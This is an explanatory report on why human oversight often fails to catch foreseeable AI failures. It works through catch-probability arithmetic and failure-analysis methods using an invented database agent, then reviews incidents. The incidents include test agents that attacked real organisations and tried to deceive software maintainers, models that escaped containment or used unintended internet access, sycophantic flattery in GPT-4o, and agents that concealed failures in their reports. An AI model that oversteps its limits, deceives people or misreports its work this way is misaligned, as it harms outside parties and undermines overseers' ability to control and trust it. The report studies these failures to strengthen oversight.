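# Limits of human oversight as a safeguard against foreseeable AI failures

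## What human oversight is and which failures count as foreseeable

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist may check head scans that an AI tool has flagged for a possible bleed, or an engineer may have to approve a command before an AI system runs it. European Union law requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Many organisations adopt it even when the law does not require it, because nobody can make these systems fully reliable and a person seems like a natural safeguard.

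Many AI failures are foreseeable. The people who build or buy a tool can usually predict that it will sometimes miss a bleed or delete the wrong file. It is much harder to predict whether a person overseeing the system will catch such a failure, and the answer depends heavily on which failure it is.

### What the term covers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This report uses "human oversight" in this sense, and "reviewer" for the person assigned to check what the system does or produces.

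The word "deliberate" excludes luck. An engineer might happen to glance at a log and spot a mistake, but the company cannot plan around that. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to designate their overseers, train them and give them a place in the structure. Even with designated overseers, it can be unclear who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their planning template on a hiring system, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two formally designated overseers could each leave the checking to the other.

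The word "intervene" in the definition excludes people who can only watch the system. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk that gives three conditions for an effective overseer: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who has the facts but cannot stop the system does not meet these conditions, and neither does someone who can stop it but whose pay depends on never doing so.

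Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define "control" and "oversight" more narrowly. Control means operational measures that people set up before a system runs, or exercise while it runs, to prevent failures. Oversight means review after the fact, or policy and governance work. It is used to find failures, repair them, or give people a reason to prevent the next one. An engineer who must approve each deletion exercises control, while one who reads through last month's deletions performs oversight. Manheim and Homewood call the two together "supervision".

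The distinction matters when somebody claims that a safeguard prevents harm, since a review of last month's deletions cannot have prevented any of them. But the boundary is blurry. Manheim and Homewood's own category of "active oversight", in which people watch in real time and may step in, looks a lot like control. They also describe an automated factory line with a quality inspector at the end. A manager can call it a machine with oversight attached or a larger system with a human control inside it, though the inspector does the same work in both cases. Most writers on the subject call all of this "human oversight". Below, the term covers both control and oversight, provided that a person does the monitoring and intervening.

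Reviewers oversee a system in three main ways. At an approval gate, the system must wait for a person's consent before it acts. In live monitoring, a person watches the system while it runs and can interrupt it. In an after-the-fact audit, a person examines records of what the system did.

A person at an approval gate is also called "in the loop", and a person who monitors live is "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. These people therefore learn late of harm to any one individual. No single arrangement is enough for an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take many actions in sequence, such as running commands or sending messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes human approval of every action as impossible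 once the chains of action grow long, and recommends human decisions at chosen points instead.

### An example: the agent and the database

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example, a company that sells software by subscription. Its engineers use a coding agent that reads and edits the company's code and runs commands. Because some faults show up only in real data, the company lets the agent read, change and delete records in its production database, the live database that holds customers' accounts and invoices. Engineers try things out on a separate test copy. One of the engineers acts as reviewer.

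*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that agents may silently edit or delete files, leak sensitive information and make unauthorised financial transactions. An ordinary agent with write access to a billing database could do any of these.

### Foreseeable by type

A failure is foreseeable if someone could reasonably have named its type in advance, even if no one could have named its time or exact form. For example, anyone who has worked with databases can predict that an AI agent with permission to delete records will eventually delete the wrong ones, even though no one can predict that it will delete 4,000 invoices on a Thursday afternoon while cleaning up after a test. Judges in negligence cases reason similarly when they consider whether the kind of accident was foreseeable, rather than its precise course.

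How broadly to define a type of failure is a matter of judgment. It should be narrow enough that somebody can describe what it would look like on the reviewer's screen, and broad enough to include every instance that calls for the same response. "The agent does something harmful" is certainly foreseeable, but it is too broad for a reviewer to look for. "The agent deletes the March invoices" is too narrow, because a plan built around it would miss the deletion of April's. "The agent deletes production records that nobody asked it to delete" seems about right.

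That a failure is foreseeable does not yet mean that a reviewer can catch it. Four cases come apart here.

In the easiest case, someone has already identified the failure and it leaves a visible sign. For example, an agent proposes a command that would delete every row of the invoice table. The approval screen shows the whole command to an engineer, whose checklist mentions deletions without a limiting condition, and the engineer refuses. This is presumably what most people picture when they say that a human will check. The engineer can catch this failure, though a tired one may still approve the command.

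A reviewer can miss a failure that somebody has already named if the evidence of it isn't visible. Suppose the task is to clean up the test copy of a database, but a connection setting points to production. The approval screen shows the command, which would be harmless on the test copy, but not which database will receive it. An engineer will approve the command however carefully they read it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, notes more generally that people at different positions see different information, so a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in one command's arguments.

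An agent's own account of its work may not fill the gap. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents that misrepresented their tools' output and on agents whose reports concealed failures. A second reviewer would not fill it either. Manheim and Homewood observe that further review can make up for human fallibility, but not for a lack of the understanding that a given type of failure requires. The same surely applies to a lack of information, since two people looking at the same incomplete screen will both miss what it leaves out.

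An overseer can also recognize a failure too late to stop it. The engineer is watching live, sees the number of invoices collapse and understands at once what has happened, but the deletion took only two seconds. Manheim and Homewood call this a speed mismatch, where the harm occurs before a person can understand and react. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also raises the concern that emergency stops and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, may not work for agents that take irreversible actions.

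Whether a reviewer catches a failure in time therefore depends on what the reviewer can still undo. Banks discover some fraud after the money has moved but soon enough to reverse the transaction. The company can restore deleted invoices if it has a good backup, but it cannot recall customer data that the agent has already sent to a stranger. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial control rooms, argues that a process whose failures run their course within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the paper concludes that nobody should build the process.

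Other failures are ones that nobody named in advance. The company asks the agent to cut storage costs, and the agent shortens how long the database keeps its change history. Three weeks later, the engineers try to undo an unrelated mistake and cannot, because the history they need is gone. The approval screen did show the command, but it matched nothing on anyone's list.

A failure like this may be missing from the company's list for one of two reasons. An experienced database administrator might have named it in an afternoon, but the company never asked one, in which case the failure was foreseeable and the list was poor. Or no reasonable effort would have found it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that some omissions are unavoidable with agents, because developers build them to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure.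 Manheim and Homewood go further for the most advanced systems, arguing that "unknown unknown" risks put in doubt the premise that people can identify risks beforehand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), however, cites research on public incident databases that found gaps between the risks developers assumed and the impacts that followed. Such gaps don't show how many of the missing failures somebody could have named, but they are a reason to be suspicious when an organisation calls an incident unforeseeable.

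A reviewer may still catch a failure that no one named in advance. The engineer might find it odd that a storage task touches the change history, and ask about it. This is one of the better arguments for having a human reviewer, since a fixed rule covers only what its writer thought of. But such catches are hard to rely on. Bainbridge noted that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so operators can practise general strategies for them but not the specific response.

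### The chain behind every catch

For a reviewer to catch a failure, five things have to happen in order:

1. The failure produces a sign, meaning some observable difference from normal operation.
2. The sign reaches the reviewer.
3. The reviewer notices it.
4. The reviewer understands what it means.
5. The reviewer acts in time to prevent or limit the harm.

The list adapts one by Gaube and colleagues, who give three preconditions for monitoring (the information is available, and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly) and two for intervening (the overseer is able to act, and a suitable action is feasible). The chain above splits availability in two, because a sign that doesn't exist needs a different fix from one in a log nobody opens. It also combines both conditions for intervening in the last step. Being able to act includes having the authority and being willing to use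 it. An engineer who understands that a command is dangerous may still not intervene if they expect trouble for holding up a release.

The chance of a catch is the product of the chances at each step:

P(catch) = P(sign exists) × P(reaches reviewer | sign exists) × P(notices | reaches reviewer) × P(understands | notices) × P(acts in time | understands)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each term takes all the earlier steps as already accomplished. Suppose that every one of the five comes to 0.9. Then

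P(catch) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

and about 41 failures in 100 get through, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. To catch nine failures in ten overall, the company would need roughly 0.98 at every step.

The probabilities must be conditional. The figure for understanding, for example, is the share of *noticed* failures that the reviewer understands, not the share of all failures. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives an exact result without assuming that the steps are independent. The result goes wrong when the figures come from different settings, for instance when the one for understanding comes from a training exercise full of obvious mistakes. A detection rate, which is the share of real failures put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches, can mislead in a similar way. It covers only failures that reach a reviewer, so it can be excellent in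 a company where half the failures never do.

If any term is zero, the whole product is zero. When the approval screen omits the name of the database, the sign has no chance of reaching the reviewer, and no amount of attention or training will change the result. When the deletion takes two seconds and nobody can reverse it, the chance of acting in time is zero. An unnamed failure usually lowers several terms without making any of them zero, because nobody designed a display for it or told the reviewer what it would look like.

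The calculation therefore has to be done separately for each type of failure. An overall catch rate of one half could describe a reviewer who catches each type half the time, or one who always catches visible failures and never catches hidden ones. In the second case, the company has a very different problem to fix.

Nuclear regulators have worked with this sort of arithmetic for some time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs estimates of how often reactor crews will fail to take a necessary action. In the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method from 2022, an analyst breaks the action into detection, understanding, decision-making and execution, with coordination between teams as a fifth element where several teams take part. The analyst judges each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, then multiplies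 the chances of success. Time has a factor of its own:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

Here P_c is the chance that the crew makes an error in one of those steps when it has enough time, and P_t is the chance that the action takes longer than the time available.

The structure applies to AI systems, but the NRC's numbers do not. Its basic error rates come from people who check their own work or have a colleague check it, and an engineer approving the fiftieth command of the day may be doing neither. The method's screening criteria are more useful. Before assuming that a crew will recover from an error, an analyst must confirm that recovery is possible, that cues will reveal the error early enough, and that at least one crew member is responsible for watching for those cues. The analyst can answer each question with a yes or no, and so identify steps with zero probability of success before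 debating whether a step deserves 0.85 or 0.9.

Manheim and Homewood suggest a coarser formula, coverage × detection × remediation, for organisations that have no other measure. The logic is the same, and the word "remediation" is a helpful reminder that, for an auditor, acting in time means acting soon enough to reverse or contain the damage.

### Why the chances do not stay put

Bainbridge gave the classic reason to doubt that the five chances in the formula are fixed properties of a reviewer. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from flight decks, where designers had automated the work because they considered human operators unreliable. The operators kept the jobs that the designers could not automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

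Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators tend to have to take over when something is already wrong and the situation demands unusual actions, so they need more than average skill just when they have less. They also lack a current picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a monitor who must respond at once has to act on very little information. Bainbridge also concluded from earlier vigilance experiments that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

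In the invented company, the engineer who used to write database commands every day now mostly approves them. After a year, the engineer may find dangerous commands harder to recognize. A better agent makes this worse, because the engineer sees fewer failures and gets less practice. Even so, an agent that fails a tenth as often as a worse one may do less harm, even when its reviewer is out of practice. But the company cannot measure how well the engineer catches dangerous commands in the first month and assume that the result will hold.

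Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and claim that oversight wears down the person who performs it. Their position paper draws part of its evidence from related activities, such as writing essays with an AI system's help. They also cite a more relevant study, in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests. These shortcuts would let a hidden failure through, but they do not by themselves show that anyone's skill had declined. Bainbridge inferred that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who do.

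## Listing the failures the plan has to catch

Engineers have long listed the ways aircraft, factories and medical equipment could fail, and two of their methods suit AI systems reasonably well. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a system part by part and list how each part could fail. They use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to examine the commands and reports that pass between the parts. They also add any failures from past incidents that neither method found.

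### The duty in European law

The European Union is making such a list compulsory for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text of this part of the AI Act, as amended to July 2026. The provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any other risks that appear in data gathered after the system goes on sale.

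The provider then has to reduce the risks it found, by designing them out where feasible and adding controls where not, until it can judge the residual risk (what remains after all safeguards are counted) acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand, and keep reviewing the process while the system is in use.

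These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring.

A company that buys an AI system cannot rely on the provider's list alone. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The maker of the coding agent in the database example cannot know that a connection setting in this company's test copy points to production. A coding agent that tidies a billing database is also probably not high-risk under the Act, so the company would be making its list for its own protection.

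### Scoring failures one at a time

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual steps of an FMEA. Analysts break the system down into functions and write down the ways in which each could fail. They trace the causes and effects of each failure, then give it three scores, commonly from 1 to 10. Severity reflects how bad the effect would be, occurrence how likely the failure is, and detection how hard it is to notice. The detection scale confuses newcomers because a *high* score is bad. The product of the scores is the risk priority number, or RPN:

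RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Finally, the analysts propose ways to reduce the risk, and they can score the failure again as if those were in place.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the method to AI. Their table of failures includes unsafe actions by an agent. They list unclear operating instructions, excessive permissions, a mistaken target and no rollback as typical causes. The warning signs include an action that does not match the scope of the task and an attempted destructive command. They suggest narrow permissions, an independent gate on actions, confirmation and rollback as controls. A company could copy much of this into its own sheet, but it would have to supply the scores itself, since they depend on what the agent can reach and who is watching.

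For the database example, one row might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Function | Remove old test data |
| Failure | The agent deletes production records that nobody asked it to delete |
| Cause | A connection setting points to the production database |
| Effect | Customers' invoices disappear and billing stops |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection | 8 |
| RPN | 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 |

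The detection score is 8 because, with no check in place, the first sign would probably be a customer's complaint. Now somebody at the meeting points out that an engineer will have to approve every deletion. Surely an engineer would notice, so the group changes the detection score to 2:

RPN = 9 × 3 × 2 = 54

The number has fallen by three quarters, although the agent, its permissions and the database have not changed. If the company works only on rows that score above 100, it will no longer work on this one. A detection score of 3 would give 81 and a score of 4 would give 108, so the decision depends on whether the engineer deserves a 3 or a 4, which nobody in the room has measured.

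A detection score of 2 is also a much stronger claim than it looks. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which deals with checks on radiation treatment, reproduces a scale used by medical physicists in which a 2 means that 0.2% of failures go unnoticed. A reviewer who succeeds 90% of the time at each of the five steps needed to catch a failure misses about 41% of failures, roughly 200 times as many. To miss only 0.2%, the reviewer would need a success rate of about 99.96% at every step. The company can choose a more lenient scale, but it should define its scores before anyone assigns one. Even then, only a measurement of its own reviewers could justify a 2.

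The gate gets no credit in this row because the approval screen does not name the database, so the detection score stays at 8 and the RPN at 216. The scores would be different if the cause were a deletion command with no limiting condition, which the screen does show. That is a good reason to give each cause its own row, even when the effects are the same.

### The trouble with multiplying the scores

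An old objection to the RPN is that it multiplies ordinal ratings, which rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the multiplication treats it as if it were.

On the radiotherapy scale, for example, moving from 1 to 2 for occurrence doubles the chance of a failure, from 0.01% to 0.02%, while moving from 1 to 2 for detection raises the chance of missing it twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%. A failure with occurrence 1 and detection 2 has the same RPN as an equally severe failure with occurrence 2 and detection 1. But the first will happen and go unnoticed ten times as often, about twice in ten million opportunities compared with about twice in a hundred million.

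Multiplying the ratings can also obscure how severe a failure is. The deletion of customers' invoices scored 54 once the group had credited the reviewer. A failure with severity 2, which the radiotherapy scale calls an inconvenience, also scores 54 if its occurrence is 3 and its detection is 9, though few managers would consider the two equally urgent.

The exercise is still useful because scoring makes people state what they believe about each failure, and someone can then ask for the evidence. But a company should not rely on the RPN alone. It can record severity in a separate column and examine every severe failure, whatever its RPN. Where it has data, it can replace a score with a probability. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the chance of a violation times the average severity of violations. That average is a poor description of an agent's failures when, as they warn is often the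 case, most are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

Occurrence scores need evidence as well. Three wrong deletions in 200 commands is a much higher failure rate than three in two million. Pan and colleagues observe that incident reports rarely include how much the system was used, so the reports can help identify causes but can't be used to calculate rates. A company that logs every command its agent runs will have that usage figure for its own system.

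The sheet should also include the reviewer's failures, because leaving them out implies that the reviewer never fails. Pan and colleagues count unclear escalation paths and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, among the human conditions that contribute to failures. "The engineer approves a deletion without reading it" can have its own causes, signs and controls, like any other foreseeable failure.

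### Looking between the parts

An FMEA works best when something breaks, but many accidents happen even though every part does what its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car ferry service in Washington state that came to a standstill because rental cars would not start on arrival. The ferries and the cars' anti-theft devices were all working as intended. The rental company had fitted the devices to disable a car if it moved with its engine off, which happened to every rental car on a moving ferry.

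Something similar could happen to the company's invoices. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to give the database clearer field names, and it does so correctly. The nightly backup copies only the fields on a fixed list, which still has the old names. From that night on, the backups contain no invoices. An analyst who considered the agent and the backup separately could easily find nothing wrong with either.

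STPA is meant to find such cases. Its users first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as the permanent loss of customers' invoices. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands to something and receives reports about it. In the example, the engineer controls the agent and the agent controls the database. For every command in the drawing, the analysts consider how it could lead to a loss. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, gives four ways, which apply to the engineer's decisions as follows:

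| How a command can be unsafe | The engineer and the agent |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to give it when safety requires it | The engineer does not refuse a deletion aimed at production |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The engineer refuses a command that would have restored deleted invoices |
| Someone gives it too early or too late | The engineer approves a large deletion before the backup has finished |
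| It ends too soon or goes on too long | The engineer suspends the agent, then lets it resume before anybody has corrected the connection setting |

The second and fourth rows would be easy to miss in a plan that thinks of the reviewer only as someone who says no.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each unsafe command might occur. Often the controller misunderstands the situation because a report is missing, late or misleading. Here the engineer believes the command will go to the test copy. Google, which teaches STPA to its teams, reports that most software developers design the commands thoughtfully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback. When introducing the method to a new team, it frequently finds that feedback is missing or inadequate.

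Leveson and Thomas describe a university's flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking. In a real aircraft, the nose dips slightly as the plane comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this, so pilots kept braking, and braked harder. The university could have blamed the pilots, trained them or bought stronger pedals, but the best repair was to the software. Similarly, an organisation whose engineers keep approving bad commands might check whether the system's design is causing the mistakes before it sends the engineers for training.

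Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. The claim deserves some caution because they wrote the method's handbook and cite talks at its own workshops as evidence. It is easy to believe the more modest claim that STPA finds some scenarios older methods miss, since its analysts look at interactions between components.

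Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried STPA on a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they pieced together from published documents. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human code review and restricted permissions. One of the unsafe commands they identified was a stop order that comes too late. This could happen without any component failing, because the decision procedure is slow or a warning sits in a queue.

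Carlucci and colleagues also caution that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards, and that nobody has confirmed that the hazards they found occur in practice. They declined to rank the hazards because estimating severity and likelihood from public documents would give a false impression of precision. STPA can therefore identify candidates for the list, but the company still has to decide which ones deserve a reviewer's time. An FMEA at least makes that decision explicit, although its arithmetic is dubious.

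### What happened at the AI Security Institute

Incidents show where lists of possible failures made in advance have failed. One of the best documented involves the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an expert government body that tests advanced AI models. The failure was in an area close to its main work.

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents can break into simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, to compare a new range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters developers normally use to block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

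Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. One maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

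The activity started on 25 July, but AISI learned of it only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of its systems. The team began investigating within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had not built monitoring for the evaluation itself. Such monitoring might have flagged or blocked the actions as they happened.

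In some runs, a faulty task description contributed by leading the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. It also contributed that nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. In FMEA terms, the occurrence score was an estimate for weaker agents and had become wrong.

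AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters, though that is easier to say afterwards. Still, someone could have written down beforehand that an agent told to attack a simulated network might attack a real one, and that type of failure is specific enough to monitor for. The particular deceptions would have been much harder to name in advance. AISI already used fine-grained limits on network access in all its other evaluations, so it had a suitable control available.

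These figures are a poor basis for anyone else's occurrence score. The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), and in 9 of 43 (about 21%) for Mythos 5 alone. But most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and the agents were working on an attack task with their usual filters off. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is building monitoring that can block actions during a run, and it will require a justification each time an agent is given internet access instead of granting it by default.

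### Anthropic's assumption about the internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own past cybersecurity tests for similar incidents two days later. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

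Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed. An empty incident file is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened. Even Anthropic's own search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company discovered in August while gathering records for an outside review.

AISI had accepted internet access as a known risk and let that decision become outdated, but Anthropic had not meant to allow access at all. It told the models they had none, and neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the environments knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic said that careful checks of every route to the internet, and live monitoring of the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It had relied on a barrier that was not there, and giving an untested reviewer a low detection score is much the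 same mistake.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It revised that view in a longer assessment in September (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way, tending to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and had recklessly pursued the task even where this could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems when it released earlier models, and it does not regard them as a new kind of failure.

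So Anthropic had already listed these types of failure, but its tests before release missed how severe they could become. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Listing a type of failure does little to identify the circumstances that cause it, and a test under the wrong circumstances can miss it.

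Anthropic has since built a test with those features. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that their surroundings were simulated. An incident can therefore give an organisation a new row in its list of failures and a way to compare models, but the occurrence score may still be largely a guess.

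Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping these cases together. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Martin points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's had a connection by accident, and AISI's had one on purpose. In Martin's view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents. This suggests that an oversight plan could include a row for any agent that reaches a system outside its task while no one is watching, so that the plan doesn't depend on guessing the route.

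### A known failure that no launch test measured

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily and tried too hard to please them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The problem had nothing to do with security, and people had plenty of opportunity to catch it. ChatGPT had 500 million users each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

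OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The company rolled it out on 24 and 25 April and watched the early results for two days. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company's published guidelines for its models discouraged the behaviour, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Yet none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and the hands-on testing by in-house experts did not explicitly cover sycophancy.

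Some of those experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI decided to launch it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users may have been worse than no check at all. Among other changes in the update, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. If people enjoy being agreed with, a sycophantic model will do well in a trial that measures what they like, and perhaps better the more sycophantic it is.

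The human testers noticed a sign that the measurements had missed. But they had no agreed description of the failure to compare it with, and OpenAI gave their unease less weight than the figures. A checklist item on excessive agreement might have helped them understand what they had noticed, and a rule that such a finding could delay a launch would have given them a way to act on it. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to the launch process and let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative.

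The update is also an example of a failure caused by the interaction between changes. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new ratings signal, better use of the model's memory and fresher data. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. A reviewer who assessed each change separately could have approved them all without noticing the problem.

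### Why lists go wrong

Lists of failures omit interactions partly because giving each failure its own row encourages people to treat the safeguards in different rows as separate. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards can weaken together. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, someone removes warning rules that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers does not. Each change is reasonable on its own, but all of them result from the same pressures, such as the wish to get work done and weariness with false alarms. A plan with four supposedly independent safeguards in January may have four weak ones by December. Someone therefore has to review the changes together periodically, even if each has already passed review.

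Other assumptions go out of date suddenly. Carlucci and colleagues note that when a company replaces the model inside its agent, its monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence of reliability applies only to the configuration tested, so changing the model, instructions or tools calls for new tests of whatever the change affects. A company that changes models every few months is unlikely to repeat the entire analysis each time. It could begin with the severe failures and the scores that depend on how the old model behaved, so each score needs a date and a model version next to it.

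Some failures are well known, but nobody is responsible for catching them. Carlucci and colleagues searched AI companies' public safety documents and the relevant laws for who was supposed to carry out each safeguard. They found no named person or team for four duties, including incident reporting and the power to pause or restrict a system. They found someone authorised to expand a system's deployment but no one authorised to reduce it. The companies may well have assigned these duties internally without saying so. A company writing its own list can check for such gaps in a few minutes by adding a column for the person responsible and seeing which cells stay empty.

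In the database example, the row for deleted production records would name the engineer who confirms the target database before any deletion, and a second person who checks that the approval screen shows the target database. It would also state which version of the agent the company's estimated occurrence score of 3 applies to. The detection score would stay at 8 until someone had planted harmless mistakes of this kind and counted how often the engineers caught them.

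## Choosing when a person checks and how the system is stopped

Once a company has listed the failures it wants to catch, it has to decide when a person will check for each one. People can set limits for an agent before it starts, approve its actions, watch it while it runs, or examine its records afterwards. A check that works for one failure may come hours too late for another.

### Four times to check

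| When | What it can catch | What it costs | What it is too late for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work begins (steering) | Failures that somebody has named and can rule out with a limit or an instruction | Foresight, set-up time and some of the agent's usefulness | Nothing, but nobody has yet seen what the agent will do |
| Approval gate | A harmful action that the reviewer can recognise from the request | Waiting and interruptions | Damage from earlier steps that needed no approval |
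| Live monitoring | Harm that builds up slowly enough for a person to interrupt | Somebody's continuous attention | Anything that finishes within seconds |
| After-the-fact audit | Wrong methods, and patterns across many actions | Hours of reading | Anything that nobody can reverse |

The term "steering" comes from *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research organisation Data & Society. The study draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well coding agents do ordinary lab work, such as running an analysis or plotting a result. The team sets a task, runs the agent, and then reviews the output and logs, rather than watching the agent continuously.

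Steering includes both limits and guidance. Limits are stronger, because an agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them, no matter what it has misunderstood. But limits need maintenance. For example, sandboxes isolate an agent's tools so that they can't do damage outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

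Deciding how much guidance to give an agent is harder. The laboratory team debated how much of the scientific method to put in an agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. An agent with too little guidance may misread the goal or ignore a constraint, but having to spell out every important detail defeats the purpose of delegating. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run.

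An approval gate works well if the harm is visible in the action itself, and less well if the action looks reasonable but rests on an earlier mistake, which seems to be common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs in which several agents had worked together on questions and programming tasks. In the larger of their two collections, the mistake typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared after a further two-thirds of the run. An AI model did the classifying, and the study did not measure how well human classifiers would have agreed with it. Still, a company that puts its only gate at the end of a long task should expect the reviewer to see a last step that looks sensible even when it rests on an earlier mistake.

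A gate also has to release exactly what the person approved. Wang and colleagues warn that the action carried out can differ from the one checked, for instance if software rewrites a command's arguments after the approval.

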